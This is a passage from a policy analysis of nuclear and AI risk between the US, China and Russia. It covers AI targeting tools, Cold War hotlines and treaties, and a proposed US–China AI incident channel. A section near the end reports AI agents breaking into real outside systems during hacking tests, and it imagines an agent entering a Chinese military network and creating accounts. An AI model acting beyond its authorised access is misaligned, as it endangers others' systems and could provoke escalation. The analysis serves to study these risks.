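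This damage affects China in two ways. First, the United States can now add warheads against Russia that could also hit China. Second, if the nuclear dialogue that the three leaders promised in Shenzhen ever begins, Russia will take part. Washington and Beijing's own disputes about Ukraine never stopped them from talking, but a worsening war there could then interrupt their talks.

### Russia's nuclear threats and China's response

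Days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Putin ordered its nuclear forces to higher readiness. In September 2022 he promised to use "all the means" available to defend Russian territory and added that this was not a bluff. In November 2024 he approved a new doctrine that widened the conditions for nuclear use.

In November 2022 Xi told the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, that countries should together oppose the use or threat of nuclear weapons. Ten days later, according to the White House, Biden and Xi jointly opposed their use in Ukraine. Nobody outside the Kremlin knows how much China's public opposition influenced Putin, and Beijing gave up little by voicing it, since its trade with Russia kept growing. That opposition is still modest evidence that China wants to preserve the taboo on nuclear use even when its closest major partner is making the threats.

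Chinese planners may have drawn a less reassuring lesson from Ukraine, that a large enough nuclear arsenal would keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan. Biden refused to send American troops to fight Russia because, he said, that would mean a third world war. But Russia's threats failed to stop the West from sending Ukraine tanks and missiles, and eventually from letting it fire some of those missiles into Russia. China was already building its new silo fields before the invasion, so the war may have strengthened the case for the build-up but did not start it.

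### Drone attacks on Russian radars and bombers

Ukraine has used its own drones to attack Russia's nuclear forces directly. On 22 May 2024 it damaged at least one early-warning radar, used to detect nuclear missiles, at Armavir in southern Russia. Soon afterwards it attacked another at Orsk, about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory, where satellite images showed signs of fire but no damage to the radar (Liang 2024, *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars*).

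A Ukrainian intelligence source said the radars at Armavir and Orsk tracked Ukrainian forces in the south. Acton (2024), in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, found this only partly convincing. The Armavir radar could probably detect Ukraine's American-made ballistic missiles over a small part of the war zone, including Crimea, so it was entangled in the conventional war. The Orsk radar faces Kazakhstan and could not help Russia in Ukraine.

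Russia's doctrine at the time allowed nuclear use in response to conventional attacks on its nuclear command system. Acton thought a nuclear response was unlikely, since Russia had other sensors and the response would be vastly disproportionate. A more likely danger was that Moscow would believe Washington had ordered the attacks to prepare for a nuclear war. The United States had complained to Ukraine about the attacks, but Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian senator and former deputy prime minister, suggested that the Americans may have known about them or directed them.

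Something similar could happen over Taiwan, which has its own missiles that can reach the mainland. If one of them hit a Chinese warning radar, Beijing would have to guess whether Taipei or Washington had ordered the strike, and it might not believe a US president who truthfully denied responsibility.

A year later, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russia's bombers with small drones launched from wooden containers that trucks had carried close to Russian air bases. Ukraine said it used 117 drones, and the security service claimed to have destroyed 41 aircraft, a third of Russia's strategic fleet. The defence intelligence company Janes compared videos with satellite images and, in *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), counted only 12 aircraft destroyed, two damaged and possibly eight more damaged. Eleven of the 12 were long-range bombers, including seven Tu-95MS aircraft, a type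 that carries nuclear cruise missiles.

AI played a small part in the attack. People spent 18 months planning it, chose the air bases and flew the drones by video, apparently over mobile phone networks. The autopilot software could also fly a drone between preprogrammed points, which is an old technique. According to the security service, some drones that lost their signal carried on "using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route", and their warheads went off automatically when they reached the chosen target. It did not say how many drones did this. AI was therefore a backup against jamming. Most of the work of finding the bombers required only a map and a satellite picture.

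Aircraft parked in the open are vulnerable to cheap drones whether or not the drones use AI. Better AI would let a small team launch many more drones at once, because each would no longer need a pilot and a radio link. But neither the United States nor China depends on bombers for its second-strike force.

Warning radars are the greater worry. They are large and immobile, and each country has only a few. A drone that takes off from a lorry a few kilometres away gives a missile-warning satellite nothing to detect, so the first sign of an attack might be that the radar stops working. Ukraine claimed responsibility for the attack on Russia's bombers, but an attacker in a crisis over Taiwan might not do so.

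Russia answered both attacks with conventional weapons and angry statements. That is somewhat reassuring, but Ukraine has no nuclear weapons with which to follow up an attack on a radar. The United States does, so China could not rule out a nuclear strike after a US attack on one of its radars.

### Software that recommends targets

The war in Gaza has produced the most detailed public accounts of what happens when software suggests targets and officers approve them. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes two Israeli tools: the Gospel, which lists buildings to attack, and Lavender, which scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

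Lavender apparently learns from surveillance data on a set of known or suspected militants. The software looks for features they share, then searches for the same features in everyone else's data. Belonging to a chat group with a suspect or changing phones often might raise a person's score. Officers set the score above which someone can become a target.

The most serious claims come from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli magazine *+972*, based on accounts from unnamed intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people and that the army knew it was only 90 per cent accurate (Meyer, *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, 2024). One officer normally spent about "20 seconds" on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male, according to Longreads' *Lavender* (2024).

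Ten officers spending 20 seconds on each name could approve all 37,000 in about 21 hours of work. If 90 per cent accuracy means that nine out of ten people on the list were militants, 3,700 were not. But it could also mean that the software judged 90 per cent of militants and 90 per cent of civilians correctly. In that case, if it checked a million adults, 30,000 of them militants, it would flag 27,000 militants and 97,000 civilians. The reported length of the list fits the first meaning better, but a commander who heard only "90 per cent accurate" would not know which meaning applied.

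Israel rejected much of this account. In *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (The Guardian, 2024), the army said that it did not use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The first claim is hard to reconcile with a 2023 presentation, cited by Human Rights Watch, in which an Israeli intelligence officer described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". But the figures of 20 seconds and 37,000 names rest on anonymous testimony, and Human Rights Watch could not establish when the army used the tools or how much other intelligence its officers consulted. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the available evidence points to speed more than accuracy.

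The United States struck targets in Iran at about the same rate as Israel had in Gaza. Israel struck more than 22,000 targets in the first ten weeks, a little over 300 a day, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). American forces struck more than 13,000 in 38 days, about 340 a day, with help from the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and suggests targets and weapons. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* also describes the bombing of a primary school in Minab on the first day, which killed more than 170 people, mostly students.

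Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that "the final decision is always made by a human", as quoted in Harding's *AI at war in Iran* (2026). A human decision was not enough at Minab. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but investigators found that the targeting staff missed the analyst's note and that their computer systems did not share information, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In a war with China, staff might miss a note that a missile brigade has nuclear warheads. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and now also uses AI to check intelligence. These changes could catch an overlooked note, but only if somebody has entered it into the system.

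In Ukraine, AI has mostly helped people process more video than they could watch themselves. A Ukrainian deputy defence minister said that software analyses more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month and maps possible targets, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). The American company Palantir supplies Ukraine with analysis software, and American officers have used Maven to help locate Russian equipment. Russia and Ukraine also build drones that can home in on a target after jamming cuts off the pilot, but as of June 2025 these had not yet transformed the fighting (Stepanenko, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, 2025).

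### What the two militaries have learned

Chinese military writers have mostly treated these wars as a reason to adopt AI faster. Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026) reviews articles by researchers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which are not official doctrine. Xu Fangming of the PLA's Academy of Military Science wrote that the Iran war sped up a shift from "human-led linear killing" to networks in which AI links many sensors and weapons. Kuang Lasheng, also at the academy, was more cautious, arguing that American software worked quickly in Iran because spies and sensors had spent years gathering data for it, and that powerful algorithms achieve little with outdated information.

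If, as Kuang argues, good targeting depends on years of preparation, Beijing has reason to worry about what American satellites and spies are learning about its missiles now, and to move or disguise its launchers before any crisis.

The killing of Iran's supreme leader in the opening strikes may matter even more. Yuan cites the destruction of Iran's leadership as a demonstration of what military AI can do. Because Xi also heads China's nuclear command, a similar strike on Beijing would hit both the political leadership and the nuclear command. Two other researchers at the Academy of Military Science concluded from Iran that distributed command and backup decision centres are necessary, though they were writing about war in general. Backup centres for the nuclear force would improve crisis stability by making retaliation more certain after a surprise attack, but they might also increase the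 number of people who could order it.

It is hard to know how much the wars changed Chinese thinking. According to NIDS, a research institute of Japan's defence ministry, the lessons the PLA has drawn mostly confirm what it already believed. The Institute for the Study of War's *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) argues that money already committed to AI-controlled swarms and large reconnaissance drones is probably skewing how the PLA interprets the fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East.

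American commanders have drawn a similar conclusion about mass and speed. In 2023 the Pentagon began the Replicator programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems against China's larger numbers. The next year Admiral Samuel Paparo, the US commander in the Pacific, spoke of turning the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. Each military also studies what the other is learning. In March 2026 *PLA Daily* published an article on winning by quantity with drone swarms. The US Army War College's *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* analysed the article and warned that China's opponents would have to spend more on cheap ways to counter swarms. Chinese readers could take that warning as a reason to build more drones.

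The Iran war is poor evidence that striking faster wins wars. Nearly nine months after it began, Iran was still attacking American forces and the few tankers trying to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victury" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). If Feldstein's view spread, it would weaken one argument against limits on AI targeting. So far, enthusiasm for AI targeting seems stronger, at least among the officers who write about it. Political leaders are more cautious in public. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that China's account of the September summit included the statement that "AI must be kept under human control".

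### When regional wars stopped arms control in the Cold War

American and Soviet leaders also had to decide whether to negotiate about nuclear weapons while fighting each other's allies or arming each other's enemies. Diplomats use the term "linkage" when a government makes progress on one issue depend on another. On 8 May 1972 President Richard Nixon ordered the Navy to mine North Vietnam's harbours, and American bombing damaged Soviet merchant ships there. Leonid Brezhnev still received Nixon in Moscow two weeks later, and on 26 May they signed SALT I, the first agreements to limit the two countries' strategic weapons.

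Other wars and invasions did interfere. In August 1968 President Lyndon Johnson was about to announce the start of those same talks when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. He called off the announcement, and the talks began more than a year late. Within days of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to postpone debate on SALT II, which he and Brezhnev had signed that June, and the Senate never voted on it.

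One difference between 1972 and 1980 was who had to overlook the war. In 1972 the Soviet leaders could set aside their anger in private, and they had good reason to, because they wanted the weapons limits and more trade and did not want Nixon, who had just visited Beijing, to move closer to China. In 1980 Carter needed 67 senators to approve a treaty with a country that had just invaded its neighbour. The invasion of Afghanistan ended SALT II's chances of approval, but the treaty was already short of votes and might have failed anyway. Both countries still largely kept to its limits until 1986, because each preferred them to an unrestricted arms race.

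China's position during the Iran war resembled Brezhnev's in 1972. The United States was bombing a Chinese partner, Xi had his own reasons to want a stable relationship with Trump, and no Chinese legislature could obstruct him. The American side has been just as free to act because neither the human-control pledge nor the AI incident channel needed a Senate vote.

A treaty that included Russia would face obstacles in the Senate more like those SALT II faced. It would need 67 votes, and Trump's party lost control of Congress in November 2026. Reuters reported that after the Shenzhen summit, Senate Democratic leader Charles Schumer called the meeting with Putin "a betrayal of the United States". While Russian troops remain in Ukraine, senators in both parties who voted for the treaty would have to defend approving an agreement with Putin as well as Xi.

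## Cold War hotlines, notifications and rules of conduct

The United States and the Soviet Union also made agreements that did not need 67 votes in the Senate, because they limited no weapons. Starting in 1963, they set up a direct telegraph line, promised to warn each other of accidents and missile tests, and wrote rules for ships that met at sea. These confidence-building measures are the closest precedent for the AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026.

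| Agreement | What triggers a message | Content | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | An emergency, as either leader judges it | Any text the leader wants to send | The other head of government |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | A nuclear accident, an unidentified object on a missile-warning system, or signs of interference with that system | An immediate account of the event | The other government, mainly over the hotline |
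| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | A dangerous encounter, or a planned activity that could endanger ships or aircraft | The facts of the encounter, or a warning three to five days ahead | The other navy, with incident reports going through naval attachés |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | A notice that some other agreement requires, or a goodwill message | A text in an agreed format | The other country's centre |
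| Launch notification, 1988 | A planned launch of a long-range land-based or submarine missile | Date, launch area and impact area, at least 24 hours ahead | The other country's centre |

### The hotline and the accidents agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one long message from Nikita Khrushchev took about 12 hours to reach President John F. Kennedy. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) made each government responsible for "prompt delivery to its head of government" of messages received on the new line. The line connected teleprinters, not red telephones, as Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013) explains. Each side wrote in its own language, so translators could work from a text. A cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through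 Tangier as a backup. A Finnish farmer once cut the cable with a bulldozer, according to the Crypto Museum. Operators tested the line every hour, and the Americans often sent passages of Shakespeare (Today In History's *Red Phone Connects Superpowers*).

The best evidence that the hotline worked comes from the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it from a carrier in the Mediterranean. President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Kosygin replied that he had passed this on to Egypt. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting. A hotline can carry threats as well as reassurances, although a clear threat may be safer than one the other side has to guess at.

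The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) traces the 1971 accidents agreement to a working group under the delegations negotiating SALT I. The agreement requires each government to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. Each must also report signs of interference with its missile-warning systems or their communications if the interference could lead to nuclear war. The country that notices the problem must report it, not the one that caused it. If Soviet warning screens had gone blank, Moscow was supposed to tell Washington at once, which would have given the Americans a chance to explain.

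There is no public evidence that either government ever reported interference under this clause. Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter to complain about the danger of the American false alarm of November 1979, which he had apparently learned about from news reports.

### Rules for ships

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships sometimes bumped each other, and aircraft made threatening passes over the other side's vessels. The Incidents at Sea Agreement banned mock attacks and required ships to stay out of the other navy's formations and keep a safe distance during surveillance. The two navies also agreed to meet every year to review what had gone wrong.

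Smith recalls in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that the US–Soviet incidents-at-sea agreement took only two nine-day sessions to negotiate, because naval staffs treated it as a practical matter and kept it out of politics. The Americans insisted on leaving out encounters between submarines. In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s (FAS). Other things had changed too, so the agreement may not deserve all the credit, but eleven other NATO members thought the idea good enough to sign similar agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

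Such rules work less well when the two sides disagree about whether a ship has the right to sail in a given area. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American warships sailing through waters the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea. Both navies knew the rules, but Washington considered the passage legal and Moscow did not.

### Routine notices

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers opened in April 1988, the American one in the State Department and the Soviet one in Moscow. They supplement the hotline and have no role in managing crises, according to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*. Their staff mostly exchange notices that other agreements require, including the 25,017 notifications under New START. The volume helps because staff who exchange messages every day know that the equipment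 works and can recognise an unusual message.

The *Agreement on Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (1988) shows how a government can give useful notice without exposing its forces. For a launch from a submarine, the government has to name only the body of water or the quarter of the ocean, which does not help anyone find the boat. A notice stays valid for four days, so a short launch delay does not require a new one. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices.

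Advance notice of a launch helps only if it reaches the people watching for missiles. On 25 January 1995 scientists in Norway launched a large rocket to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews thought it might be a missile from an American submarine, and President Boris Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase that would let him order a nuclear launch. Norway had told the Russian Foreign Ministry weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the message to the radar crews.

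### The American and Chinese versions

China and the United States have imitated several of these agreements. In January 1998 they agreed to set up a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety. It provided for regular meetings between officers but, unlike the 1972 agreement, had no detailed rules for ships and aircraft. The two countries' leaders had a telephone line from 1998, and their defence ministries opened a separate secure line in 2008.

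American officials have repeatedly found that nobody in Beijing would talk when it mattered:

| Event | American attempt | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| May 1999: American aircraft bomb China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake | President Bill Clinton tries to telephone President Jiang Zemin | Jiang takes a call about a week later |
| April 2001: an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot | The US ambassador tries to reach Chinese officials | Hours pass before anyone answers |
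| August 2022: the speaker of the US House visits Taiwan | Pentagon leaders call their counterparts | The calls reportedly go unreturned |
| February 2023: an American fighter shoots down a Chinese balloon | The US defence secretary requests a secure call | China refuses, blaming the American response |

American calls to China during a crisis can go unanswered for political reasons, which are harder to fix than technical faults. Chinese officers generally cannot discuss a crisis with a foreign government until the party leadership has decided what to say, and Beijing has also used silence to show anger. Calls have sometimes gone through. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, the top American officer, telephoned his Chinese counterpart to say that no American attack was coming, because intelligence suggested that Beijing feared one. Such fear makes striking first more attractive,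 but there is no way to know how much the calls changed Chinese thinking.

In 2014 the two defence ministries agreed on rules for encounters between ships, and they added rules for aircraft a year later. The Pentagon nevertheless counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. American officials reported fewer after Biden and Xi reopened military contacts in late 2023. The rules were the same in both periods, so orders from Beijing probably affected the number of risky intercepts more than the rules did.

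Notice of missile tests remains voluntary. In September 2024 China fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific for the first time in more than 40 years. The Pentagon said it had received some advance notice and called this a good step, while Japan complained that it had heard only a warning about falling space debris. No agreement required China to tell the United States about that test or its 2026 test over the Pacific.

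The US and Chinese militaries held the fourth meeting of a working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). The Chinese defence ministry said the officers had discussed how to avoid "misunderstanding and miscalculation" but announced no new terms.

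### China's seat-belt objection

Chinese officials have compared safety rules to a seat belt that encourages a reckless driver to speed. American ships and aircraft patrol close to China far more often than Chinese ones patrol close to the United States, and Beijing argues that the way to avoid accidents is for the Americans to stay away. Li Shangfu, then defence minister, made this argument at a conference in Singapore in June 2023.

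Rules that make each patrol safer could still lead to more collisions if they encouraged the United States to patrol much more often, though there is little sign that they do. Suppose the United States makes 500 patrols a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision, for an average of 0.5 collisions a year. If new rules halved the risk per patrol but the number of patrols rose to 1,200, the average would rise to 0.6. But Washington patrols to gather intelligence and to assert what it sees as legal rights, and it was doing both long before 2014.

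The other half of the objection is harder to answer. If danger discourages some American patrols, rules that remove the danger deprive China of an advantage. The Soviet navy had more to gain from such rules than China does, because its ships followed American fleets around the world. China may gain more from them as its navy sails further from home. In February 2025 Chinese warships held a live-fire exercise between Australia and New Zealand, and Australia complained that it had received too little warning.

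The two countries are in more similar positions on AI, since companies in both build and test powerful agents, and either government could have to explain an accident. Beijing might still suspect that an incident channel lets American laboratories take risks as long as any accident is followed by a prompt apology.

### What the AI incident channel still lacks

News reports quickly compared the AI incident channel with the nuclear hotline; the headline of *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it "nuclear-hotline-style". As of early December 2026, however, the public texts did not specify most of what the Cold War agreements had.

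The channel lacks a definition of an incident. According to EconoTimes, Bessent described it as a way for either government to notify the other of a serious incident involving "its" models. That is clear enough for a model that an American company runs on its own computers, but Chinese companies publish models that anyone can download. If criminals in a third country used one to break into the Pentagon, it is unclear whether China would have to report it. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

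Bessent's description also covers only reports from the government responsible for an incident. The 1971 agreement required a country that detected interference to notify the other, and this may be the more valuable requirement. Victims often discover an intrusion before the responsible government has heard of it, and they need a channel for asking about it.

Nobody has announced who will staff the channel. The choice matters because an AI company will usually know about an accident before its government does. Shortly before the September summit, OpenAI called for "secure channels of communication" between governments and the operators of critical infrastructure, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). A warning might have to travel from a company to Washington, then to Beijing, and then to the engineers who run the network, a longer route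 than the one on which the Norwegian notice of 1995 got lost.

Neither government has published a deadline for replies. American and Chinese security experts warn in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave leaders only minutes to judge whether the other government was attacking. Beijing's habit of waiting for a political decision before replying would be far too slow. Letting duty officers on both sides acknowledge a notice and pass it to technical staff without asking permission would help, and the political reply could come later.

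It is also unclear whether the channel covers military systems. Economic officials arranged it, while the two militaries are working on a separate memorandum. If an AI agent escaped from a company and entered a military network, the incident could fall under both channels, and each office might assume that the other was handling it.

The *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1989), between the United States and the Soviet Union, offers some usable language. It defined interference with command networks as actions that "hamper, interrupt or limit" the systems used to control forces. A military that learned it was causing harmful interference had to stop it quickly. But the agreement applied only in peacetime and only to forces operating near each other, so it would not have covered an agent on a server thousands of kilometres away.

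### An example of a notice

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model also entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. An agent that mistakes real computers for a simulation could enter a Chinese military network, though none of these incidents involved one.

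Suppose an American company's agent does so one evening. It enters a supply network that serves several Chinese missile brigades, some of them nuclear. At 22:00 GMT Washington sends this notice:

> This is our first notice of a serious AI incident. At 18:40 GMT today an AI agent under test at an American company began entering computers outside its test network. We believe one of them belongs to a Chinese military supply network. The company disconnected the agent at 21:05. No US government agency ordered this activity or knew of it in advance. The agent copied files and created two administrator accounts. We attach the account names, the internet addresses it used and a log of its commands. It may have left software that is still running. We do not know whether it entered other military networks. We ask you to block these addresses and tell us whether the activity has stopped. We will send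 a second notice by 01:00 GMT. Our duty officer and a company engineer are available now on the attached number.

The notice gives Chinese engineers something to do other than prepare for war. They can close the two accounts, search for leftover software and compare the log with their own records. By admitting what Washington does not know, it also avoids a promise that the next discovery might disprove. A suspicious officer could read the same message differently:

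| Statement | What China could check | Why it might be a cover story |
|---|---|---|
| The times, addresses and accounts | Whether they match its own records | A spy agency could give away one break-in to hide another |
| The company disconnected the agent | Whether the traffic stopped at 21:05 | Hackers also go quiet once they have a way back in |
| No agency ordered it | Almost nothing | A government that had ordered it would write the same sentence |
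| Software may still be running | Whether a search finds any | The warning could excuse whatever China finds later |
| The request to confirm that it has stopped | Nothing | The answer would show how well China monitors the network |

Suppose Chinese officials initially put the chance of an accident at 20 per cent. They think Washington would send a notice after 80 per cent of real accidents, but would also send a false one after 40 per cent of spying operations that risked exposure. By Bayes' rule, a notice that merely denies spying raises their estimate only to 33 per cent. Suppose instead that the notice reveals two accounts that the Chinese had not found. Spies would be reluctant to give those up, so officials might expect such a notice after only 5 per cent of spying operations. If they also expect it after 80 per cent of accidents, their estimate rises to 80 per cent.

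Details that are damaging for the sender to reveal therefore do the most to reassure the recipient. The agent's log might be the best evidence, especially if it showed that the agent treated the Chinese network as part of an exercise. But sharing the log would also reveal how the company's model works, and China might suspect a forgery. Within an hour or two, Washington would need the company's consent or the power to release the log without it.

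Even a good notice might not convince Chinese officers during a war. If fighting over Taiwan had already lowered the initial probability that the intrusion was an accident to 2 per cent, the same detailed notice would raise it to only about 25 per cent. Timing also matters, because if the officers had found the intruder at 20:00, they would have spent the two hours before the notice wondering whether an American attack had begun.

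### Useful but modest, or a substitute for limits

Lonergan argues that the AI dialogue and the channel are not arms control, because they don't restrain either country's AI, don't change the balance of power between them, and have no means of verification or enforcement. Lonergan considers them confidence-building measures, which could still reduce the risk of accidental or inadvertent escalation. By that standard, the channel would be worth having if it made even one frightening intrusion easier to explain.

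A less friendly view is that such measures replace limits. Leaders get something to announce at a summit, the public is told the danger is being handled, and both militaries carry on as before. There is some evidence for this. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed the dialogue while rejecting "a globalist scheme of control". Washington also kept chip export controls out of the September talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Neither fact proves that officials are using the channel to avoid limits, but it is easy to see how they could.

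The Cold War record does not support treating crisis-management agreements and arms limits as alternatives. The hotline agreement came two months before a treaty that banned most nuclear tests, and Washington and Moscow signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement one day before SALT I. But the smaller agreements did not guarantee larger ones, and the Soviet arsenal grew enormously in the nine years after the hotline opened. Today Washington and Beijing have no draft limits on military AI, so an incident channel would not displace any. Critics would have a stronger case if either government later rejected a workable limit by arguing that the channel was enough.

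## Cold War weapons limits and whether AI limits could be verified

Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements in May 1972, together known as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against those missiles. Three later treaties set broader limits and let each side check the other more closely.

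| Treaty | Main limits | How each side checked |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Silos frozen at 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet; submarine launch tubes capped at 710 and 950 | Satellites and other remote sensors |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | 200 interceptors each, cut to 100 in 1974 | Satellites and other remote sensors |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km; 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles destroyed | Satellites, data exchange, five types of on-site inspection |
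| START I, 1991 | 1,600 missiles and bombers each, with 6,000 warheads | Satellites, data exchange, flight-test data, twelve types of inspection and exhibition |
| New START, 2010 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, with 1,550 warheads | Satellites, data exchange, notifications, up to 18 inspections a year |

The SALT I totals come from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the INF totals from Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, and the START limits from the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022).

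### How each side checked the other

In 1972 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would admit the other's inspectors. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) relied instead on "national technical means", the diplomatic term for satellites, radars and other sensors that work from outside a country's borders. Each side promised not to interfere with these sensors or deliberately hide its forces from them. The negotiators chose limits that these sensors could check. Satellites could photograph a new silo during construction, so the agreement froze the number of silos but did not limit spare missiles, which could be kept indoors. Neither side could enlarge a silo by more than 10 to 15 per cent, because a larger one might hold a heavier missile.

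The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) limited radars as well as interceptors. A nationwide defence needs large radars, which take years to build and are hard to hide. The treaty required new warning radars to be at the edge of the country and face outward, which would make them much less useful for guiding interceptors over the interior.

Later treaties also used telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. SALT II, which never entered into force, banned encoding this data when that would impede verification, but it let the testing country judge which data mattered. START I closed most of that gap by requiring each side to hand over recordings from every test flight and the information needed to interpret them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1991). Either side could also ask the other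 up to seven times a year to display mobile launchers and bombers in the open.

The INF Treaty brought inspectors onto American and Soviet soil. They had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked like it from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how experts built a detector that told the two missiles apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads, so nobody had to open the missile.

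New START inspectors visited bases with deployed weapons up to ten times a year. Their hosts had to list how many warheads each missile at the base carried before they knew which missile the inspectors would choose. The inspectors then counted the warheads on that missile, which the hosts could cover to hide the design but not the number. If one missile in 20 had carried an undeclared warhead, inspectors choosing ten missiles a year at random would have had a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one in a year and a 92 per cent chance over five years.

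According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, "No treaty is '100% verifiable'". The American standard in the 1970s was to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond.

Russia's refusal to take part in New START's checks showed that American intelligence could rule out a large violation without them, but not a small one. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but said that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year.

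### Why these limits worked

The treaties covered silos, submarines, bombers and large missiles, which governments ordered from a small number of factories and kept at known bases. A country could cheat, but cheating enough to matter would have been hard to hide because it would have taken a lot of metal and many people.

The rivals had also reached rough parity. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the most senior American officer when SALT I was signed, considered the two countries roughly equal in strategic nuclear weapons, according to Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente*. The Soviet Union had more launchers, while the United States had more warheads and bombers, so each government could defend unequal limits at home. The United States and China have no such parity today. Equal limits would raise a different problem if Russia joined, because a cap of 1,550 deployed warheads per country would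 leave American planners facing a combined 3,100 Russian and Chinese warheads. Perry World House doubts that the Cold War model can be adapted to three nuclear peers.

Good verification alone could not preserve a treaty. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it wanted more missile defence. It also detected that Russia was building a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty, and accused Russia of the violation for five years. Russia did not end the violation, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

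### How multiple warheads escaped SALT I

The Interim Agreement capped launchers but let both sides modernise the missiles inside them. It did not limit multiple warheads, or MIRVs, so either side could replace a single-warhead missile with one that carried three or ten and stay within the cap.

In 1970 the Americans proposed a ban on MIRVs that required on-site inspections, which Moscow was certain to refuse. The Soviet side proposed banning production but not testing, and Washington had no way to check what Soviet factories were making. A paper from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, also finds that Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger were betting on MIRVs to restore American superiority. They misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would build its own.

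The two countries added about 12,000 warheads over the next decade, according to Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions*. The Soviet Union's heavy missiles became a particular worry. They carried about 3,080 warheads before START I halved that number to 1,540. Aiming two at each of the 1,054 American silos would have taken 2,108, leaving nearly a thousand. American silos became much more vulnerable even though SALT I had stopped the Soviet Union from building more silos. In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world", according to Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009).

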